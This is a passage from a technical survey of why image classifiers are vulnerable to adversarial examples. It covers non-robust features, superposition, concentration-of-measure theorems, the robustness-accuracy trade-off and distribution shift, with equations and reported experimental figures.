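They also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the network as it learns. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. The altered pictures contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and much more robust than usual. When the team built the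 pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore strongly influences whether a network becomes fragile.

The same account covers transfer attacks. Two networks that learn the same fragile patterns should fail on the same altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels. The more a design learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled it.

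### Objections to the mislabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019, with replies from the original team. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained traces of ordinary, robust features. An attack that pushes a dog towards "cat" might make the picture slightly more cat-like in ways a person would recognise if the changes were stronger. Goh trained a linear model on the randomly labelled pictures using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test. Leakage could explain a good part of the 63.3%. With the shifted labels, the same method scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the more reliable result.

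*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment with altered pictures is another case of this. The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the leaked information consists of features that work on ordinary pictures, as they had claimed. Their shifted-label experiment supports this answer. The labels in that experiment followed a fixed rule, so whatever the new network learned from the old one must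 have come through the altered pixels.

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain almost nothing useful. Each step of his attack pushed a picture towards a wrong class for the target network while pushing it towards the correct class for ten other networks. With a budget of 8/255, the results fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these pictures, the new network scored 2.5% on the ordinary test, compared with 23.7% using projected gradient descent.

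His black and white pictures also show that a network can become fragile when the data contains no fragile patterns. He trained a deep network on 10,000 pictures, one in ten of them mislabelled, until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on nearly all test pictures, although a linear model can withstand a change of 0.9. The network was robust when he stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from overfitting.

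Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that the examples that taught a new network nothing were the ones that failed to transfer, as their account predicts. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can exploit either kind of weakness, but one who attacks through a substitute model needs the kind that separate models share.

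In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness under training methods that do not rely on labels, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They describe these features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. Networks they trained by such methods on robust features alone were still largely vulnerable to strong attacks, so removing non-robust features from the training data may not be enough.

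### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different question: how many images, of any kind, would a network confidently call a cat? For a class $c$ they define the set

$$M_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class and $D$ is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold*. It can include noise and anything else that receives more than 90% confidence.

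To sample the set, they begin with an image of pure noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 90%. They repeat this from many random starting images and then measure how widely the results spread. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the sample along the $j$-th of $D$ perpendicular directions, chosen so that the variations along them are uncorrelated. The *participation ratio* is

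$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the sample spreads equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio. For example, one direction with a variance of 9 and ten with a variance of 0.1 each give 100/81.1, or about 1.2. A second measure compares the distances from each sampled image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, because these distances become more similar as the dimension rises. This measure needs an enormous sample when the dimension is high, so it gives only a lower bound on the dimension of the networks' sets.

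Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy (the share of ordinary test pictures classified correctly) of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried, was zero at a budget of 8/255. Averaged over the classes, the dimensions were:

| | Participation ratio | Neighbour method |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
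| Set accepted by the standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The mismatch also appears with larger pictures. On ImageNet, a standard network's sets had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. The caption-matching model CLIP gave similar results, and its set for a meaningless string of letters was as large as its sets for real captions.

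Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so any picture of a dog has a "cat" image very close to it. They expected more robust networks to have sets of lower dimension that lie further from a typical image.

They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and both expectations held. The average squared distance from a random image to the set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the largest. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, both far above the values for natural images.

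Some classes did better than this average. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and sampled images looked recognisably like those animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the samples looked like noise. But even in robust networks, where the sets had fewer dimensions, the main directions in which the sampled images varied overlapped with those of natural pictures only slightly more than expected by chance.

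### Derivation and correlation in the dimension study

Only a simplified model derives a link between dimension and distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the network's set with an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ directions and is perfectly flat in the rest. They place its centre at random and ask how far away another random image is. The gap between two random images has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. Each flat direction therefore adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other $d$ directions the gap has a length of about $\sqrt{d/6}$, and the ellipsoid covers part of it:

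$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10 they put the squared distance at about 500 when $d$ is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid extends in every direction.

This makes the intuition precise but does not produce an adversarial example. A squared distance of 50 is equivalent to changing every value by about 33 brightness steps, four times the usual limit. The flat directions are also an idealisation. If a network is more than 90% confident in an image, a small enough change in any direction will leave its confidence above 90%, so no real set is perfectly flat. The model also does not explain why training produces such large sets.

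For real networks, the evidence is a correlation. Salvatore and colleagues compared already trained networks and did not lower the dimension of one while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training, the main way to make networks robust, could lower dimension and raise robustness without either change causing the other.

The sampling method may also explain part of the correlation. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and therefore have nearly the full dimension. With a robust network, the search has to move much further, and the samples can come to share a pattern. Dimension and distance would then partly measure the same thing. The distances are more reliable, because searches that started from natural pictures gave similar, slightly smaller values.

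### More features than dimensions

Another proposal concerns how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think a layer represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. To represent more features than that, the network must use overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*.

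Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length one, a reading of feature $j$ from the layer's output $h$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain three of them at full strength, which changes the network's reading of feature $j$ by 0.3. The network can learn to ignore an error of that size. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 changes the reading by 1, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present.

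Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the storing of more features than a network has units, makes networks vulnerable. They used small networks that had to encode 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one appears rarely, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit, apart from a dip when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The effect also ran the other way, since making the networks more robust through adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit.

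Their evidence from ResNet18, a realistic image network, is indirect because they had no way to control superposition there. They trained a second model to break the network's internal outputs into separate features. This worked better on more robust versions of the network, which suggests that features overlap less in those versions. An attack by projected gradient descent raised the number of active features at the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if interference were at work, but the single-step attack raised it only to 128.

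*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the correct answer is always known. The input lists pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. When the layer instead had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed to change the network's answer without also changing the correct one. When the number of dimensions was fixed, adding classes lowered the network's accuracy under attack.

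The successful attacks closely matched the directions that the overlaps predicted, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the main test network was linear, so algebra alone makes its gradient point almost exactly in the predicted direction. The transfer results are stronger evidence. When the classes were unrelated in the training data, separately trained networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

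Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to vision transformers, a common type of image network, and trained them on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between classes predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. Interference between classes in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions, although features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

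### What a repair would have to change

Several of these accounts are compatible. Linearity explains how small changes add up, while fragile features and superposition explain why networks are sensitive to changes in particular directions. Superposition might also help explain why networks accept such huge sets of inputs. A linear layer that reduces 3,072 values to two leaves 3,070 directions in which the picture can change without affecting the output.

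The main disagreement is over where the sensitive directions come from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to the data, and Gorton and Lewis to the way the network stores features. Both explanations can account for the mislabelling experiment, because alterations that exploit interference would also contain traces of useful features. They predict different results for a network with room to store every feature separately. If the patterns in the data are fragile, that network would still learn them because they improve its accuracy, and so it would remain vulnerable. If superposition is the main cause, the network should be robust. The 1,000 failed attacks fit the superposition explanation but don't rule out the other, because the artificial task contains no fragile patterns to learn.

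Salvatore and colleagues also doubt that fragile features are the whole cause, because robust networks accept a smaller set of images overall. Their doubt is reasonable, since a network that merely ignored a fragile pattern would accept images with any amount of it, which should make the set larger.

If the linear account is right, engineers need models that are much less linear near the data, and training methods that can fit them. Researchers tried such models in 2014 but could not train them successfully. If fragile features are the cause, engineers have to change the data or the training objective so that training no longer rewards those features. This may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the features help predict the class. However, Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find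 it. Cleaner labels or less overfitting would be enough to remove the fragility that Nakkiran produced.

The dimension study implies that a network must assign low confidence to nearly all possible images, including noise. In some theorems, the vulnerability comes from the dimension of the input, which designers can rarely change, but the set of images a network classifies confidently also depends on its training. Under the superposition account, the remedy is more internal dimensions per feature, or fewer features, and Gorton and Lewis expect a lasting trade-off between robustness and capacity. Wider layers help only if the trained network uses the extra dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened a standard penalty on large parameters, the number of dimensions their network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and interference between features affected the attacks much more.

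Researchers cannot use adversarial training to decide between these explanations, because it fits most of them. It discourages fragile features by design, it reduced superposition in the small networks, and the sets of inputs accepted by networks trained with it have lower dimension. To separate the causes, they would have to change one of them in a realistic network without adversarial training, and then measure the network's robustness.

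## Theorems on whether vulnerability can be avoided

The explanations in the previous section concern the networks that training produces. In 2018 several groups asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples, and proved that for some kinds of data none can. Their proofs rely on a property of high-dimensional spaces, and the main dispute is whether real images share it.

### Concentration of measure

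Almost all of the surface of a sphere with thousands of dimensions lies close to the equator, whereas much of an ordinary globe's surface lies far from it. If the sphere has a radius of 1 and 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of its surface lies within 0.036 of any flat slice through the centre. A cap around one pole that holds 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to the cap. Mathematicians use the term *concentration of measure* for this effect, in which any set that holds even a small fixed share of the probability lies a short distance from almost everything else. If the set consists of a classifier's errors, almost every input is close to an error.

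The normal (Gaussian) distribution gives exact figures. Suppose that each of an input's $n$ values comes independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and $E_\eta$ the set of all inputs within an $L_2$ distance $\eta$ of an error. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, is

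$$P(E_\eta) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E)) + \eta\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a single value from the bell curve falls below $t$. For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. The right-hand side reaches 99% when $-2.33 + \eta = 2.33$, so at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this calculation. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that errors are hardest to reach when they fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the classifier is wrong exactly when the first value is below −2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. To reach an error, an attacker only has to lower that value. It exceeds 2.33 in just 1% of inputs, so lowering it by 4.65 is enough for the other 99%. Any other arrangement with the same error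 rate puts the errors at least as close to most inputs.

The inputs themselves get longer as dimensions are added. Their typical length is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for 3,072 values and 388 for 150,528. The change needed therefore shrinks relative to the input, and a much better classifier gains little:

| Error rate | Distance that covers 99% of inputs | Share of length, 3,072 values | Share of length, 150,528 values |
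|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.65 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.05 | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 7.08 | 12.8% | 1.8% |

### Four theorems from 2018

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

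They then proved a limit for this data that holds for any model. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, with $p$ at least one half but below 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. The limit does not apply to a perfect classifier, which is possible here because a point's distance from the centre determines its class. Gilmer and colleagues found one by training a network on an unlimited supply of points. The network's decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and the network classifies every point correctly if all 500 axes have lengths between 1 and 1.3. When they trained it on only a million points, most axes fell outside that range, but it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points because the errors in the axes cancelled out on typical inputs.

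*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. The proof applies concentration twice. Inputs near the classifier's errors make up at least half of the space, and inputs near that half make up almost all of it. The theorem requires only that the classifier has some fixed error rate, such as 1%. It covers spheres, Gaussian data, and any data whose $n$ parts are independent. For data with independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. A training set is a list of independent examples, so a similar result holds for poisoning. These results prove that nearby errors exist, but an attacker also has to find them. For some of these distributions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks whose running time grows only as a fixed power of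 the input size.

The other two theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes $d$ random values from the bell curve and turns them into a picture, and moving those values by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier

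$$P(\text{a change of size} \le \eta \text{ alters the answer}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ the right-hand side is 83%. If the generator keeps the average length of its inputs, a typical picture has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is relatively small when $d$ is large and $L$ is not. Here $d$ is the number of random values the generator uses, not the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that many of the same changes can fool two classifiers that rarely disagree, which gives transfer attacks a theoretical basis.

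Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number $U$, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, with a probability of at least

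$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The exponent includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026.) For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, $U = 1$, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of its images. Divided equally among 3,072 values, that distance changes each by less than five brightness steps. The guarantee is much weaker under an $L_\infty$ budget. A classifier that tests only whether one pixel value is above 0.5 divides the cube in half, and a budget of 8/255 can change its answer on only about 6% of images.

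Shafahi and colleagues note that the theorem also does not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", because such a classifier can leave most of the cube without a class. An attacker could still alter images to make the classifier answer "don't know", which would leave an approaching spacecraft without a pose estimate.

If a classifier labels every possible image correctly, any small change that alters its answer must also alter what the image shows. For such a classifier, the last two theorems would mean that tiny changes can turn a picture of one kind of object into a picture of another. Photographs do not seem to behave like that, which is a reason to doubt that they meet the theorems' assumptions.

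### Whether real images meet the assumptions

In the Gaussian example the data varies equally in every direction, but real images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to such data. Under the $L_2$ distance, the 4.65 must be multiplied by the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose inputs still have a typical length of 55, but nearly all their variation is spread equally over ten directions, roughly the number Salvatore and colleagues measured for natural pictures of one class. The standard deviation in each direction is then about 17.5, and the distance grows from 4.65 to about 81. That is more than the typical length of an input, so the theorem no longer usefully limits robustness.

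Measurements on standard image collections support this. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of errors that would be far from most handwritten digits. They found one that covers 1% of digits, and the average $L_2$ distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the network is far more fragile than geometry requires.

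Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate such limits from data. Prescott and colleagues used a better search and found that a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10 could in principle have a robust accuracy above 93% at a budget of 8/255, compared with about 82% under the earlier method. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of current networks' vulnerability. Their result describes where errors could lie if the correct label of every image were already known, so it does not show how to train such a classifier or that training could find one.

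Shafahi and colleagues' theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about density. If every image in a class stays within a box that covers 90% of the range of each of 3,072 values, the box fills only $0.9^{3072}$ of the cube, a fraction with 140 zeros after the decimal point. The density $U$ is then correspondingly high, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker can move an image a distance of about 10, or about 46 brightness steps per value.

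Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated pictures. They drew the smallest possible box around each class and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average $\lambda$ ranged from 0.80 to 1.28 across the three collections, and at 96 by 96 it ranged from 2.27 to 2.91. Even with the lowest of these averages, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change to a value reaches half the full brightness range. Real attacks on these pictures typically needed changes of less than three brightness steps. The volumes are rough, because the team made most of the images in each class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred or more originals, and the true classes may be larger.

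Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that small volumes are necessary for robustness. If a classifier's error rate under attack is at most $\delta$ at an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, then at least one class must have a region $S$ such that

$$P(S) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. If the regions are also separated by more than twice the budget, apart from a small overlap with probability $\gamma$, a classifier exists whose error rate under attack is at most $\delta + \gamma$. It gives each region's label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of that region.

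They also constructed an example on the sphere, where the 2018 theorems seem strongest. One class lies at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a chosen pole, and the other spreads over the rest of the sphere. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class across the boundary. Almost all of the second class is near the equator, too far from the boundary to be pushed across. The earlier theorem remains true but guarantees nothing in this case, because the density of the first class has no upper limit. Pal and colleagues do not provide a general method for finding robust classifiers, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are separated enough.

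Higher-dimensional inputs nevertheless make trained networks easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For one adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the typical change needed per value fell from about 6.6 brightness steps at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.2 at 400 by 400.

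Shafahi and colleagues had shown that such a trend can come from training. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the best possible robustness relative to image size. Yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool, while adversarially trained networks kept roughly the same relative robustness. Networks for CIFAR-10 were also far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits with almost the same number of values per image, so image complexity matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorems probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

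### The comparison with human vision

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues covers any classifier, including a person. If photographs came from a smooth generator with many dimensions, small changes would fool people as well. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argued that if people resist such changes, photographs cannot come from such a generator. For a generator that uses 100 random values to imitate CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of 10% of the image's length as a vector would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only 0.02% fooled an ordinary network, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one, so a classifier could be far more robust than either without contradicting the theorem.

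People are not perfectly robust, however. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google altered pictures to fool image networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong class. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps.

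These effects are small compared with those on networks, which often misclassify nearly every altered picture. The comparison is also uneven, because researchers can follow a network's gradient but not a brain's, so they tested people only with changes designed on networks (a transfer attack). Human vision is good evidence that a system can classify photographs much more robustly than current networks do, but nobody knows how well people would resist an attack designed directly against them.

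### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume almost nothing about the data and instead assume that the network's parameters are random, as they are before training. Earlier work covered networks in which every unit connects to every input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

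The proof uses rotations. Consider an input with $d$ numbers at each position, and rotate all of these lists of numbers in the same way. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so the network is as likely to treat the original input in a given way as any rotated version. For networks built from functions such as the arctangent, half of the rotated versions receive a positive output and half a negative one. Rotations in high dimensions are concentrated too, so most versions lie close to one with the opposite sign. For any fixed input $x$, with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, a change of relative size

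$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\cdot r$$

reverses the sign of the output. The number $r$ is at most 1, and is smaller when the lists at different positions point in different directions. Daniely proved a similar result for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

A probability of 99% requires $\tau \approx 13$. With 1,000 numbers at each position, the change is then at most 41% of the input's length, or about 1.3% for a random input with at least 1,000 positions. A colour photograph has only three numbers per position, so the limit is larger than the length of the image. The theorem proves that such a change exists but does not give a way to find it. It also applies only before training, so it suggests that networks start out fragile but does not show that they must stay fragile.

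### Data, parameters and computation

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it can require many more training examples than learning one that is merely accurate. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two classes of Gaussian data with opposite means and enough noise that the classes overlap slightly. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. To resist attacks within a fixed $L_\infty$ budget, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This gap does not appear in a second task, where the input values are always +1 or −1. There, a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes the attacker's changes and needs no extra examples.

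The number of parameters matters too, according to *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021). They considered models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and are concentrated, the steepest slope of such a model must be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the labels, but it needs about $nd$ to do so smoothly. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. The figure would be lower if the pictures effectively have fewer dimensions. A steep slope somewhere also does not prove that most inputs have an adversarial example nearby, and adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible without ensuring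 that training finds it.

Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn examined the computing time in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019). They constructed an artificial task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the robust classifier, but no efficient *statistical query* algorithm can find it. Such algorithms use the training data only through averages, as idealised versions of most training methods do. The result shows that robust learning can be computationally hard even when data is plentiful, but not that it is hard for photographs. (Proving that a finished network is robust is a separate problem, and is also hard in general.)

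### The disputed trade-off with accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that on some data, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust. In their task, one input value matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of many other values is mostly noise, with an average slightly above or below zero depending on the label. Averaging these noisy values gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can shift each one by twice its average can make them favor the wrong class. A classifier that ignores them and uses only the first value is 95% accurate with or without the attack. On this task, any classifier with an accuracy of $1-\delta$ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

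Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues for a similar trade-off in the last layer of image networks. An ordinary last layer multiplies the network's internal features by weights. Wang compared it with a layer that chooses the class whose centre is nearest, and calculated that a change in the features usually alters the ordinary layer's scores by a larger proportion. The ordinary layer should therefore distinguish classes more finely but be easier to attack. This does not establish a general trade-off, because an answer depends on the difference between scores, not the proportional change in one of them. Both layers separate any two classes with a flat boundary in the space of features, so the greater robustness that Wang measured for the nearest-centre layer is probably due in large part to the features that training produces.

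*A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020), disputes that this choice is necessary for photographs. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance between pictures from different classes in several standard collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest pictures from different classes differed by about 0.21, or 54 brightness steps. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could turn two pictures into the same image only if they were within 16 steps of each other. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated by at least twice the budget, some smooth classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes within that budget.

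This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose artificial classes overlap. It depends on a finite collection of pictures, and new photographs could lie closer together. Yang and colleagues found that the networks they tested still lost accuracy when trained for robustness. They attributed the loss to training methods that either do not make networks smooth enough near the data, or do so but generalise poorly.

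## Failure on inputs unlike the training data

The attacks described so far slightly change an ordinary input. A model can also fail on unaltered inputs when they come from conditions that its training data did not represent well. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a *distribution shift*. An attacker can exploit this difference without computing a gradient, by making the model operate in the conditions where it performs worst.

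### Kinds of shift and a bound on the error

Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that input $x$ occurs with correct output $y$. It factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the correct answer for each input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a pose estimator trained on pictures taken in soft light may be used in harsh sunlight. The pictures look different, but the lighting doesn't change which pose is correct.

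In *label shift*, the proportions of the classes, $P(y)$, change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a satellite's cloud filter discards 95% of cloudy pictures and, by mistake, 5% of clear ones. If half of all pictures are cloudy, 5% of the discarded ones are clear. Over a desert where only a tenth are cloudy, 32% of the discarded pictures are clear, although the filter's error rates for cloudy and clear pictures are the same.

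*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. A temperature that indicates a fault in a new satellite may be normal after years of ageing, so more data from the early years would not correct the model.

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a standard bound on the error after a shift, for tasks with two classes. Let $S$ stand for the training conditions, $T$ for the new ones, and $H$ for the set of models that training could choose from. For any model $h$ in $H$, the error rates $e_S$ and $e_T$ satisfy

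$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + D + \lambda,$$

$$D = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|P_S(h \neq h') - P_T(h \neq h')\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,\big[e_S(h) + e_T(h)\big].$$

The term $D$ is the most that the disagreement between any two models can change from one set of conditions to the other. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve across both.

The proof compares $h$ with that best model, $h^*$. In the new conditions, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher than in the training conditions. In the training conditions, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. With a training error of 2%, $D$ of 10% and $\lambda$ of 3%, the error after the shift is at most 15%.

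Engineers can estimate $D$ from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ depends on correct answers for inputs from the new conditions, which they often lack. For flexible models such as neural networks, $D$ can also be too large for the bound to be useful. If $H$ contains two networks that agree on every input from the training conditions and disagree on every new one, $D$ is 1 and the bound permits any error rate.

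### Weaknesses that a test score can hide

Even without a shift, a model may do badly in some rare condition. Suppose a model is 95% accurate overall but only 10% accurate in a condition that makes up 2% of its data. It must then be about 96.7% accurate on the rest:

$$0.98 \times 0.967 + 0.02 \times 0.10 \approx 0.95.$$

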